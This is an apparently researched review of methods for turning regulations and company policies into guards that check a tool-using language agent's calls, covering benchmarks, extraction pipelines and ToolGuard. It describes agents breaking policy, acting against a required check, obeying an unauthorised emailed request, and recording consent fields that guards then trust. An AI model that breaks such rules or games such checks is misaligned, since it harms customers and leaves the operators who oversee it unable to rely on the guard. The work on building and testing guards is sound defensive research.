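# Extracting enforceable rules for language agents from regulations and platform policies

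## What it takes to turn a policy text into a rule an agent must obey

A language agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. Tools are functions that developers have connected to the model, such as one that looks up a flight reservation and another that cancels it. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which names the function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model generates its next step. Because such an agent can refund money or delete records, the organisation that deploys it needs it to follow the same rules as an employee in the same job. Those rules exist mostly as prose in regulations, company handbooks and the terms of online platforms.

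Since 2024, researchers have built systems that turn policy text into rules that a program, called a guard, can check. The guard runs after the model writes a tool call and before the function executes, and it either allows the call or blocks it. Suppose an airline forbids cancellations once a passenger has flown part of the trip. A guard on the cancellation tool would read the flight dates from the reservation, compare them with the current time, and block the call if any of the flights had already left. A programmer could write that guard quickly, but a real policy may contain hundreds of such requirements, in a document that wasn't written to be turned into code. It is still unclear how much of the conversion language models can do, and how to check that they have done it correctly.

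### Why the prompt is not enough

Developers commonly put the whole policy into the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation starts, and trust the model to apply it without a guard. The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this practice, and later work on guards often returns to that benchmark. Each task combines a written policy, tools that read and change a database, and a simulated customer, played by another language model with instructions that the agent cannot see. The tasks cover two domains, a shop and an airline. The airline domain has 50 tasks, 2,000 reservations and six tools that change data.

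The researchers wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one final state of the database. After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches that state and that the agent's replies include any facts the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

An airline needs an agent that gets the same case right every time, so Yao and colleagues also defined pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The reported score averages these estimates over tasks. An agent that succeeds in three trials out of four has a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 3/6 = 0.5 and a pass^4 of 0. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts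 succeeds, would give the same agent a score of 1 at k = 2.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop fell below 25%. Removing the policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's shop score only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its successes came from common sense and not from the policy. In the airline domain, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score dropped from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's airline score dropped only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so it made almost no use of the policy when the prompt included it.

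These scores also reflect errors other than policy violations. Of 36 failed GPT-4o runs that Yao and colleagues examined in the shop, about a quarter came from a wrong decision under the rules, and more than half came from wrong arguments or wrong information. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) revised the two original domains and added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. They checked 100 airline conversations by hand and found 13 in which an error by the simulated customer made the task impossible.

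It is therefore better to look only at tasks where the agent should refuse. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports these separately for GPT 5.4 on the τ²-bench airline tasks, with the policy in the prompt and no guard. The model's pass^1 was 0.64 and its pass^4 was 0.46 over all 50 tasks, compared with 0.865 and 0.750 on the 24 tasks that required it to withhold a forbidden change. That is a large improvement on 2024, but the agent still failed at least once in four attempts on a quarter of these 24 tasks.

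Longer documents are harder for agents to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, with a different version of the handbook for every task. The best of thirty model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. The grading is strict, with about 13 criteria per task, and allowing one miss roughly doubled the leaders' scores. But some failures are the kind that worry a compliance officer, such as running a required check and then acting against its result, or carrying out a plausible emailed request that the sender had no authority under the handbook to make.

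Repeating the policy before every action does not help much either. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, on 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Pass^10 rose from 0.227 to no more than 0.273. The underlying problem is that a policy in the prompt is one more input to the model that picks the action, and nothing then checks the action against the policy.

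### Two starting points from 2024

The first systems to add such a comparison did not extract rules from long documents. *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a library of safety regulations assembled from government advice pages, commercial safety tips, Asimov's laws of robotics and sentences that GPT-4 generated and people checked. At each planning step, a search model added the five most relevant regulations to the agent's prompt. A separate inspector, also GPT-4, compared the proposed action with these regulations and sent back criticism, and the run stopped if the agent kept repeating the same mistake. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.15 to 2.56 for GPT-4 agents and from 1.22 to 2.02 for GPT-3.5 agents. GPT-4 also assigned these scores, which weakens them as evidence.

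TrustAgent kept its regulations in natural language. One of them requires the correct dose for the patient's age, weight and condition. A language model can assess whether an action meets that requirement, but no program can determine this without a dosing table.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write code that checks an agent's actions against rules. The operator supplies a short statement of the rules, called a "safety guard request", and a description of the agent to be protected. For each action, the model drafts a plan and turns it into a program, and the program's result decides whether the action goes ahead. The team tested this on a hospital database with access rights for three staff roles, and on a web agent with six rules that the team wrote, such as one that bars users without a driving licence from renting a car. With GPT-4, the guard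 classified 98.7% of the hospital cases and 90.0% of the web cases correctly.

With the same rules in the working agent's own prompt, accuracy was 81.0% in the hospital test and 77.5% in the web test, and only 3.2% of legitimate hospital queries ended with access granted and a correct answer. A separate model that judged compliance with the rules without writing code reached 97.5% and 82.5%. So nearly all of the gain in the hospital test came from moving the check to a separate model, while in the web test the code added a further 7.5 points.

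All of this work started from ready-made rules. Xiang and colleagues also supplied two functions that the generated code could call, one to check access and one to check rules. Systems that extract rules from policy documents arrived in 2025. They include ShieldAgent, which builds weighted rule circuits, and Zwerdling and colleagues' ToolGuard, which turns policy clauses into guard code attached to tools.

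### Splitting one policy by hand

The cancellation rules in τ-bench show what extraction involves. In the 2024 text, a customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business passengers may always cancel, while economy and basic economy passengers may cancel only if they bought travel insurance "and the condition is met". If the customer has already used any segment of the trip, the agent cannot help and must transfer the customer to a human. A passage near the top of the policy also requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and obtain an explicit yes. The cancellation tool enforces none of the eligibility rules. As the policy states, "The API does not check these for the agent".

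A clause is a passage that states one or more requirements, and an atomic rule is a requirement that cannot be split further. Zwerdling and colleagues divide an abridged version of this policy into three atomic rules. Dividing the full text somewhat more finely gives five.

| Atomic rule | Tool | Condition for the call | Exception | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | `cancel_reservation` | The agent has the user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling | None | Conversation |
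| Unused trip | `cancel_reservation` | The customer has flown no segment | None | Flight dates and times, current time |
| 24-hour window | `cancel_reservation` | The customer booked within the last 24 hours | The airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business, or the insurance rule holds | Booking time, current time, flight status, cabin class |
| Insurance | `cancel_reservation` | The customer bought insurance and has a covered reason | Unnecessary within 24 hours, in business class, or if the airline cancelled the flight | Insurance record, reason for cancelling |
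| Confirmation | Every tool that changes a booking | The agent has listed the details and the customer has answered yes | None | Conversation |

A guard needs these rows joined in the right way. Written as one expression over predicates (statements that are true or false at the moment of the call), the policy comes out as:

*allow the call if* identified AND unused AND confirmed AND (within 24 hours OR airline cancelled OR business OR (insured AND covered reason))

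A guard that ignored the brackets and required every row would turn away a customer who falls ill a week after buying an insured ticket, because that customer fails the 24-hour test. Refusing what the policy permits is called over-blocking. A restated rule can also permit what the policy forbids. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains an agent prompt that restates these cancellation rules as numbered checks. Its insurance check covers the cabin class and whether the customer bought insurance, but omits the requirement that the reason for cancelling be covered. Under that version, an insured economy passenger who changes plans gets a cancellation that the original policy forbids. The restated rule is clear and easy to program, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not express exactly what its source clause requires.

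Part of the difficulty comes from the policy text itself. The 2024 insurance clause refers to "the condition" without explaining it, and the covered reasons, health and weather, appear in the section on booking. An extractor that works through the document one section at a time will miss them. Barres and colleagues later reworded the clause to require a reason "covered by insurance" and put the four grounds for cancelling in a list. This helps, but the covered reasons are still in the booking section.

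The confirmation rule has a different kind of gap. Its list of actions that change the database, from booking to updating passenger information, omits cancelling. Cancelling clearly changes the database, so the rule should sensibly apply, and Zwerdling and colleagues attach it to the cancellation tool. But applying the rule there is an interpretation that somebody should approve.

Whether a guard works in practice depends on the entries in the data column. Booking time and cabin class are fields in the reservation, but the reason for cancelling is whatever the customer typed, and a customer who learns that illness is covered may well report an illness. Even the unused-trip rule requires a time zone conversion, because the policy gives the current time in Eastern Standard Time and departure times in local time.

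### From clauses to a measured result

Doing this for a whole document takes several steps. Someone has to separate the clauses that state requirements from those that only describe, such as the list of membership levels. Each requirement then needs a structured record of its condition, exception and data, like a row of the table. The next step, binding, links each rule to the tools whose calls it controls. One rule may bind to many tools, as the confirmation rule does. The rule also needs a form that a machine can evaluate, which may be program code, a logical formula, a policy language or a set of weighted rules that yields a probability. People or programs should check the rule against the source and against test cases before it is used. Finally, someone has to score the extraction as a whole.

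That score is usually computed against a gold set, a list of clauses or rules that people have annotated by hand. Precision is the share of the extractor's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the gold set that the extractor found. If the gold set for an airline policy has ten atomic rules and an extractor returns eight, of which six match, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

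A missing rule leaves a tool without a guard. Zwerdling and colleagues put more weight on recall because an expert reviewing the output can strike out a spurious rule more easily than spot a missing one. Many papers also report coverage, the share of the source's requirements that at least one extracted rule represents, though they disagree about what to count. All of these metrics depend on what counts as a match. If the annotators accept the insurance rule as one of the six even though it omits the covered reason, precision, recall and F1 are the same as if the rule were complete, but the guard approves cancellations that the airline's policy doesn't allow.

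## Finding the enforceable clauses and recording them as structured rules

A person can split an airline's cancellation rules by hand, but regulations are far longer. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline called Policy→Tests that turns a policy document into a list of structured rule records. The pipeline finds the clauses, records them as rules and notes which ones a program could test, but it leaves the guard itself to other software. The paper reports counts for most steps, which show where requirements get lost.

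Article 10(5) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act is a good test case. Its original version allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process especially sensitive personal data, such as health data or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. It set six conditions, (a) to (f). Under (a), the provider must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Under (d), no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Under (f), the provider's records must explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the aim.

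### From document to candidate clauses

The pipeline first removes boilerplate, then cuts the text into spans and labels each with an identifier and its place in the document. Datla and colleagues tried three sizes of span. Single sentences produced few duplicate rules, but the rules lacked qualifications stated in neighbouring sentences. Windows of several sentences gave the model more context, but because the windows overlapped, the model repeated rules from one to the next. Whole paragraphs worked best, though the researchers give no figures.

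On its own, condition (d) reads like a blanket ban on sharing health data. Only the opening sentence of Article 10(5) limits it to data that a provider processes to correct bias. For this reason, *From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026) also uses the numbered paragraph as its unit for EU law, and keeps every lettered point attached to the paragraph above it.

The next step, clause mining, is optional. It uses fixed patterns, not a language model, to find words of obligation, exceptions, named actors, deadlines, thresholds and cross-references, and it gives less weight to definitions. This saves money because the language model later reads fewer spans. However, the filter can miss obligations that contain none of these cues or that run over several bullet points, and Datla and colleagues did not measure how many it misses.

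Nair and Anish measured how well a language model, rather than patterns, performs this step. The model had to find clauses that imply some behaviour of a software system, which may lack "shall" or "must", and separate them from clauses that bind a person but require nothing of software. GPT-5 labelled each clause separately and justified the label in one sentence, because prompts that asked only for the label gave inconsistent results on clauses that grant rights or state exceptions. Six requirements engineers labelled all 574 clauses of the AI Act and all 398 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The model's macro-averaged F1, the mean of its scores on clauses with and without a requirement, was 0.78 on the AI Act and 0.82 on the GDPR. In *EURO-5K* (2026), models that looked only for reporting duties reached a precision of 85–87%, but they too missed some.

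### Filling in the record

Policy→Tests then gives a language model a few examples and has it turn each candidate clause into one or more atomic rules, each with a fixed set of fields. For condition (a), Datla and colleagues published only the requirement, so the other entries below come from the wording of the Act.

| Field | Entry for condition (a) |
|---|---|
| Source | AI Act, Article 10(5)(a), with the identifier of the span |
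| Actor | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| Data domain | Special categories of personal data |
| Context | Detecting and correcting bias |
| Hazard | Needless processing of sensitive data |
| Conditions | The provider intends to use such data for this purpose |
| Exceptions | None |
| Requirement | Verify and document that other data would not suffice |
| Evidence signal | Inspection of the data, or a signed statement |

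A record also holds a severity level and a label for whether the rule is testable. It has no field for a tool, so somebody still has to bind the rule to particular tool calls. The hazard, conditions, exceptions and requirement are free text, which a guard cannot run until somebody turns them into predicates over data that the system holds. Anyone who reuses the format exactly as published in the paper's appendix will also be unable to record conditions or exceptions separately, because it has no fields for them and rejects any field it does not list. The paper's text describes both fields, and its results include scores for them.

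The requirement in the table already differs from its source. Condition (a) is about whether other data would work, but the model has added the duty to document this, which comes from condition (f).

A second model then judges the rule, checking for missing hazards, empty scopes, evidence that nobody could verify, and exceptions that conflict with the requirement. When it finds a fault, another model makes the smallest edit that repairs it. None of these checks compares the rule with its source clause word by word, so the judge could well miss the extra duty to document. Datla and colleagues did not have people check the judge's verdicts, and relied on the gains in their scores as evidence that the judge helps.

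Three more checks are optional. One rejects rules without suitable evidence. Another paraphrases the source clause slightly and tests whether the extracted rule flips, for instance from a duty to a prohibition. The third looks for contradictions with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. If one rule requires deleting a customer's file after a year and another forbids deleting it, the solver can detect the conflict, provided that both rules use the same predicate for deletion. Free-text requirements may not meet this condition, since "erase the file" and "do not remove the record" share no words that a solver could match. Datla and colleagues set out to examine the value of all three checks, among other controls, but report no separate results for any of them.

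### Duplicates and amended laws

A long policy often states the same obligation in several places. Policy→Tests first merges records whose main fields are identical. It then converts each rule into a vector that represents its meaning and merges pairs from the same document and scope whose vectors are close together.

Datla and colleagues illustrate this with conditions (a) and (f) of Article 10(5). The model had extracted one rule telling providers to "verify and document" that other data would not suffice, and another telling them to record why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The researchers regard these as one obligation, and the pipeline merged them. This looks like a mistake, because a provider could keep a record of its reasons even though synthetic data would have served, which meets (f) but breaks (a). Another provider could have no alternative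 to the sensitive data and fail to write anything down. The two rules resemble each other largely because the extraction step had added a documentation requirement to (a).

The law also changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) deleted Article 10(5) and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. The European Commission's *Article 10* page now shows only a note in place of paragraph 5, so a record that cites that paragraph refers to deleted text. The conditions now appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, but a second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, so the actor field in the old record is too narrow.

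Datla and colleagues note that users can rerun the pipeline on a new version of a document. Some changes would still go unrecorded, because the record has no field for the date a rule starts to apply. The same amendment postponed the obligations for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Which rules a program could test

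In the tagging step, a language model labels each rule by whether it has an objective pass-or-fail test. It also selects the kinds of evidence needed to check compliance. The eight options include system logs, configuration files, access records and the system's inputs and outputs. For testable rules that involve inputs and outputs, the pipeline can also generate example prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke a violation.

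Datla and colleagues ran the pipeline on four documents: articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, parts of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the US standards institute), the privacy rule under HIPAA (the US law on health information), and Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI.

| Document | Candidate clauses | Extracted rules | After merging | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
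|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 8–15 | 21 | 63 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST framework | 60 | 122 | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 56 | 94 | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft standard | 88 | 196 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| Reported total | 276 | 522 | 427 | 58.8% | 50 |

The rows fall short of the totals by 51 candidates, 47 extracted rules and 42 merged rules, so the totals must include a fifth document. The section on annotation confirms this, since it refers to five sets of rules, one of which has 42. The percentages imply that about 12 of those 42 rules (29%) were testable, a lower share than for any document in the table.

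For a guard, the last column matters more than the testable share, because a rule that an auditor can test by reading the project's files doesn't help a guard judge a tool call. Only 50 of the 427 rules, about 12%, were testable from inputs and outputs, and none of these came from the AI Act. The share a guard can test could be somewhat higher, because a guard may also be able to read logs or access rights before a call runs.

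Article 10(5) mixes conditions that a program can enforce with conditions that it can enforce only partly or not at all. A guard on a file-sharing tool could enforce condition (d) if the sensitive files are labelled. Condition (e) requires deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The guard could enforce the retention limit because it is a date, but whether the bias has been corrected is a matter of opinion. For condition (f), a program can check that the record contains a reason, but not whether the reason is good. Condition (c) requires "suitable safeguards", and a program can't look up what is suitable.

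### How closely the records match human ones

Datla and colleagues built a gold set to score the extraction. Two annotators independently decided whether a span contained any rules, then wrote out the rules, filled in the fields and judged whether each rule was testable. A senior reviewer settled disagreements. The annotators trained on 30 items, and 5% of their later assignments were items with known answers, so the researchers could notice if standards drifted.

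Cohen's κ measures agreement between annotators, corrected for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The trained annotators reached a κ of 0.83 on which spans contain rules and 0.76 on which rules are testable. They agreed less on the hazard, where κ was 0.64, and on the actor, meaning whom the rule binds, where a related measure gave 0.63.

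Annotators for the gold set saw only the candidate clauses that the pipeline had already selected. Any obligation that clause mining missed is therefore absent from the gold set, and the omission cannot lower any score computed from it. Nair and Anish avoided this weakness by labelling every clause of their two regulations.

| Document | Gold spans | Coverage | Span F1 | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
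| EU AI Act | 20 | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST framework | 33 | 0.71 ± 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 0.76 ± 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft standard | 71 | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Coverage here is the share of gold spans that at least one extracted rule cites, regardless of the rule's content. A rule that reverses the meaning of its paragraph still covers it, and one rule is enough to cover a paragraph with six conditions. Even by this lenient measure, the pipeline missed almost half of the AI Act spans. Because the sample had only 20 AI Act spans, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.75.

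Field similarity compares content. For the actor, data domain and context, one shared item is enough for a full score. For the remaining fields, a language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The average includes all gold spans. If uncovered spans count as zero, as the definition suggests, average similarity on the covered spans alone was between about 0.34 and 0.44. Nobody has established what score a usable rule would get, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the rules closely match strong human baselines.

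Some of the reported numbers cannot be right. For the AI Act, the pipeline predicted 11 spans on average, against 20 in the gold set. Even if all 11 matched, recall would be 0.55 and F1 could not exceed 0.71, but the F1 listed in the table is 0.79.

The reported accuracy of the testability label is also doubtful. In all four rows it is identical to coverage, including the confidence interval. This could happen if the label was correct on every covered span and uncovered spans counted as errors, but two trained annotators did not agree that well. The same column may instead appear twice. Either way, readers can't rely on the accuracy figure for the label used to send rules towards enforcement.

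Datla and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that adds parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

| Model and steps | Coverage | Span F1 | Field similarity | Requirement similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, extraction only | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| with judge and repair | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| with merging as well | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
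| GPT-4o-mini, extraction only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| with judge and repair | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| with merging as well | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

In the table, judge and repair raised coverage by one span for GPT-5-mini but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini, although the paper's text reports an improvement for both models. The similarity of GPT-4o-mini's requirements to the human versions also dropped by about a third, which is a serious loss because the requirement is what a guard would enforce. Merging lowered both coverage and similarity for GPT-5-mini, perhaps because it sometimes joins rules that should stay separate.

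The coverage values in the ablation all correspond to whole numbers of spans out of 71, the size of the Microsoft gold set, so the experiment probably used only that document. All six values are higher than the 0.75 in the main results for the same standard, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The F1 values for GPT-5-mini are again higher than is possible given its coverage. The ablation therefore gives little reason to add the judge when the extracting model is weak, and only slightly more reason when the model is stronger.

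Processing the four documents cost only about $20, used about 42 million input tokens, and took between half an hour and three hours per document. At five to eight minutes per rule, experienced annotators would need roughly 32 to 51 hours for the same 385 rules. This comparison omits the time people need to review the pipeline's output, and the similarity scores are so low that a reviewer would have to check most rules against the source text.

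### A guard with three HIPAA rules

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change what an assistant does. They picked three HIPAA rules that could be tested from inputs and outputs: use health information only for permitted purposes, do not use genetic information for insurance underwriting, and disclose any payment behind marketing. They encoded these in NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a language model, and ran each check on the assistant's reply. They gave 60 prompts to both the guarded assistant and an unguarded copy. Twenty were harmless, 20 disguised a forbidden request, and 20 were "compositional," a term the paper does not define. A language model judged every reply against the rule.

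The overall violation rate fell from 0.34 to 0.05. It fell from 0.58 to 0.08 on disguised requests and from 0.42 to 0.06 on compositional ones. With 20 prompts in a group, one violation should add 0.05. A rate such as 0.58 is not a multiple of 0.05, so it must average several judgements per prompt in some way that the paper does not describe.

The result shows that checking replies against a few well-chosen rules can stop many violations. It reveals little about extraction, because the people running the test chose three of the 77 rules and the judge worked from the extracted record rather than the HIPAA text. If a record had left out a qualification, both the guard and the judge would have missed it. The researchers also don't report how often the guard blocked acceptable replies, and an assistant that refused every request would have had a violation rate of zero.

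### How extraction goes wrong

Datla and colleagues are frank about the kinds of clause that defeat their pipeline. The examples below are invented to match their list.

| Failure | Policy text | Extracted rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Refunds over $500 need written approval from a manager | Refunds over $500 need a manager's approval | A spoken yes is enough |
| Cross-reference | Share booking details only with the persons named in section 3 | Share booking details only with authorised persons | The guard has no list to check |
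| Unclear timing | Close the account within 30 days of the final bill | Close the account within 30 days | The guard may count from the wrong day |
| Nested exception | No refunds on sale items, except faulty ones, unless the label described the fault | No refunds on sale items, except faulty ones | Customers get refunds for faults they knew about |
| Several parties | The courier informs the shop of a delay, and the shop informs the customer | The courier informs the customer of a delay | The shop's agent has no duty to tell anyone |
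| "May" read as "shall" | The agent may ask for a second proof of identity | The agent must ask for a second proof of identity | Customers with one document get no service |

The last row over-blocks, and the first and fourth let through actions that the policy forbids.

The automatic checks do not help much here. As Datla and colleagues acknowledge, the contradiction check, evidence requirement and merging step address other problems, and a rule can be consistent, verifiable and unique but still misrepresent its source. Human reviewers in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) found the same problem in logical versions of GDPR provisions. The model repeatedly made errors when abstracting from the text, including omissions and overly broad rules, which automated verification could not reliably detect.

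### Who decides that a clause is checkable

Policy→Tests relies on a language model to assign the testability label. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examines whether models can do this. A predicate counts as decidable if a fixed procedure over stated facts gives the exact answer without interpretation. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, whether it met the deadline is decidable by comparing two dates, but whether a conflict is material requires judgment.

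A model can mislabel a predicate in two ways. It can label a judgement as decidable, which Rhodes calls over-claiming. The guard then runs a check that cannot settle the matter and approves actions that nobody has assessed. The model under-claims when it labels a decidable predicate as a judgement, which wastes a language model call on something a line of code could do. Over-claiming is harder to notice, because wasted calls show up on a bill but nothing flags an approval that rests on the wrong check.

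Rhodes collected about 22,000 labels on 832 predicates from four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. On two benchmarks with obvious answers, labels from pairs of models agreed almost perfectly, with κ between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 predicates from the AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The four models' labels were not unanimous on 65% of the AI Act predicates. A further 73 predicates came from the rules of a deployed credit agent. The error rates below are partly recalculated from the published precision and coverage.

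| Model | Over-claims, regulations | Under-claims, regulations | Over-claims, agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules. Rhodes attributes this to agent rules looking mechanical because they mention data fields. One rule forbids setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The field is easy to read, but the agent writes it, so checking it shows only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

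Rhodes tested whether the models disagreed because their instructions were too vague, using a longer version that added a decision procedure, boundary rules and eight worked examples. Disagreement on the AI Act predicates fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 regulatory predicates where the models newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time, while answering "decidable" every time would have scored 74.6%. Replacing the eight examples with eight others that were equally correct raised the accuracy to 75.9%. On the agent's rules, the overall rate of disagreement stayed at 33% with the longer instructions.

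Requiring all four models to agree works better on regulations. There, 97% of the predicates that all four labeled decidable were decidable, although the method found only 21% of the decidable predicates. On the agent's rules, where all four tend to label too many predicates decidable, precision fell to 83%.

Rhodes then had a model write a check for each predicate and tested the check. The first version of the test compared the check's results with another language model's verdicts. High agreement was weak evidence that a predicate was decidable, because the judging model made the same kind of mistake as the models that had labelled the predicate. The final procedure, COVER, drops this comparison and accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write, gives a different result when those fields change, and gives the same result when someone rewords the record. On the agent's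 rules, COVER accepted 20 predicates, three of them wrongly, whereas unanimous agreement had accepted 41, seven of them wrongly. Precision therefore rose only from 83% to 85%, with about half as many automated checks. COVER also cannot detect a check that covers only part of an obligation.

These results have clear limits. A language model supplied the reference labels for the regulations. The over-claiming rates on agent rules come from 24 predicates from one company, and some of those predicates came from rules marked as needing both a check and a judgement. When one person sorted 53 FINRA rules by hand, the models still disagreed with each other, but all of them now tended to under-claim, which is the safer error. The models are also old. Rhodes later added one small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which over-claimed on 92% of the agent's judgement predicates. The results don't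 show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes, and the "cannot" in the paper's subtitle is stronger than the evidence supports.

For most companies, it is simpler to have people sort the rules once, before the agent goes into service. The annotators in the Policy→Tests study agreed fairly well on which rules were testable, though that is a broader question than whether a guard could decide a rule at the moment of a call. ToolGuard archives the policies that it cannot check. Rhodes objects that nobody could review every predicate on every action, and cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations. But an agent that can call only a dozen tools will encounter few of those restrictions, and a reviewer who knows the tools can also see which data fields the agent can write.

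## Attaching clauses to tools as guard code or checklists

An extracted rule has no effect until someone attaches it to the tools whose calls it should control. ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM Research, does this by writing a Python function for each tool. PolicyGuard, a newer system, keeps the rules as a written checklist for each tool, which a second language model reads whenever the agent tries to change data. A direct comparison of the two on the same airline tasks found a drawback of guard code that ToolGuard's own evaluation could not have revealed.

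### Mapping the policy onto tools

ToolGuard does its extraction once, before the agent goes into service. It starts from the policy document and a machine-readable description of each tool. For every tool, a language model then makes these passes:

1. Create: list the policies that apply to the tool, each with a name, a description and the passages that support it.
2. Add: look again for policies that the first pass missed.
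3. Split and merge: break compound policies into atomic rules, especially where "or" joins the conditions, and merge duplicates.
4. Review: decide whether a guard could check the rule before the call, using the call's arguments, the conversation or other tools. The model archives any rule that fails, with an explanation for a human expert.
5. Correct references: compare the cited passages with the document.
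6. Generate examples: describe situations that obey the rule and situations that break it, then look for gaps and add more.

For the rule on unused trips, one example might be a customer who cancels a week before departure, and another a customer who has already flown the outbound leg. The examples help readers see how the model understood the rule, and they later become tests. An expert can edit everything in an interface that shows policy sentences that no rule refers to.

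The paper treats this review as optional. According to the released package's PyPI page, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the developers separated extraction from code generation so that a person would check the rules in between. However, the command described on that page runs both steps by default.

Zwerdling and colleagues wrote a correct mapping by hand for the 14 tools in τ-bench's airline domain. One of them drafted it and two others reviewed it. They then scored each model's mapping by comparing the passages it cited for each tool with those in their own.

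| Model | Recall | Precision | Grouping | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The grouping score, a version of the Rand index, measures how often the model and the human annotators agree on whether two passages belong to the same rule.

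GPT-4o missed nearly a quarter of the relevant passages, and Zwerdling and colleagues care more about recall than precision because reviewers find missing rules harder to spot. By that standard, GPT-4.1-mini is arguably the better mapper, since it found more passages and had the same F1. However, it grouped them much less well, and the researchers continued with GPT-4o. None of these scores measures the wording of the rules, so a rule that cites the right passage but misstates it still gets full credit.

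The airline policy is also short, and all of it concerns the airline. When the researchers added retail policies from another benchmark after it, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Adding irrelevant airline rules they wrote lowered it to 0.67. F1 fell less, to 0.71 and 0.73, when the irrelevant text came first. A hundred-page company handbook contains far more text irrelevant to any given tool, so the mapper would probably do worse there unless someone picked out the relevant chapters first.

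### From examples to guard code

ToolGuard uses test-driven development, writing the tests before the code that has to pass them. Ordinary software first turns the tool descriptions into a skeleton of data types, tool signatures and empty guards, which is more than 800 lines long for the airline. A language model then converts each example into a test. The tests can't depend on a live booking system, so the model also makes up the replies of other tools, such as a flight with two economy seats left for a party of three. Finally, it fills in the guard, runs a type checker and the tests, and revises the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

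A guard can use the arguments of the call, the conversation so far and any tool that only reads data. For the airline's cancellation rules, a simplified guard might look like this:

```python
def guard_cancel_reservation(reservation_id, chat, api):
    booking = api.get_reservation_details(reservation_id)
    check_identified(chat, booking)
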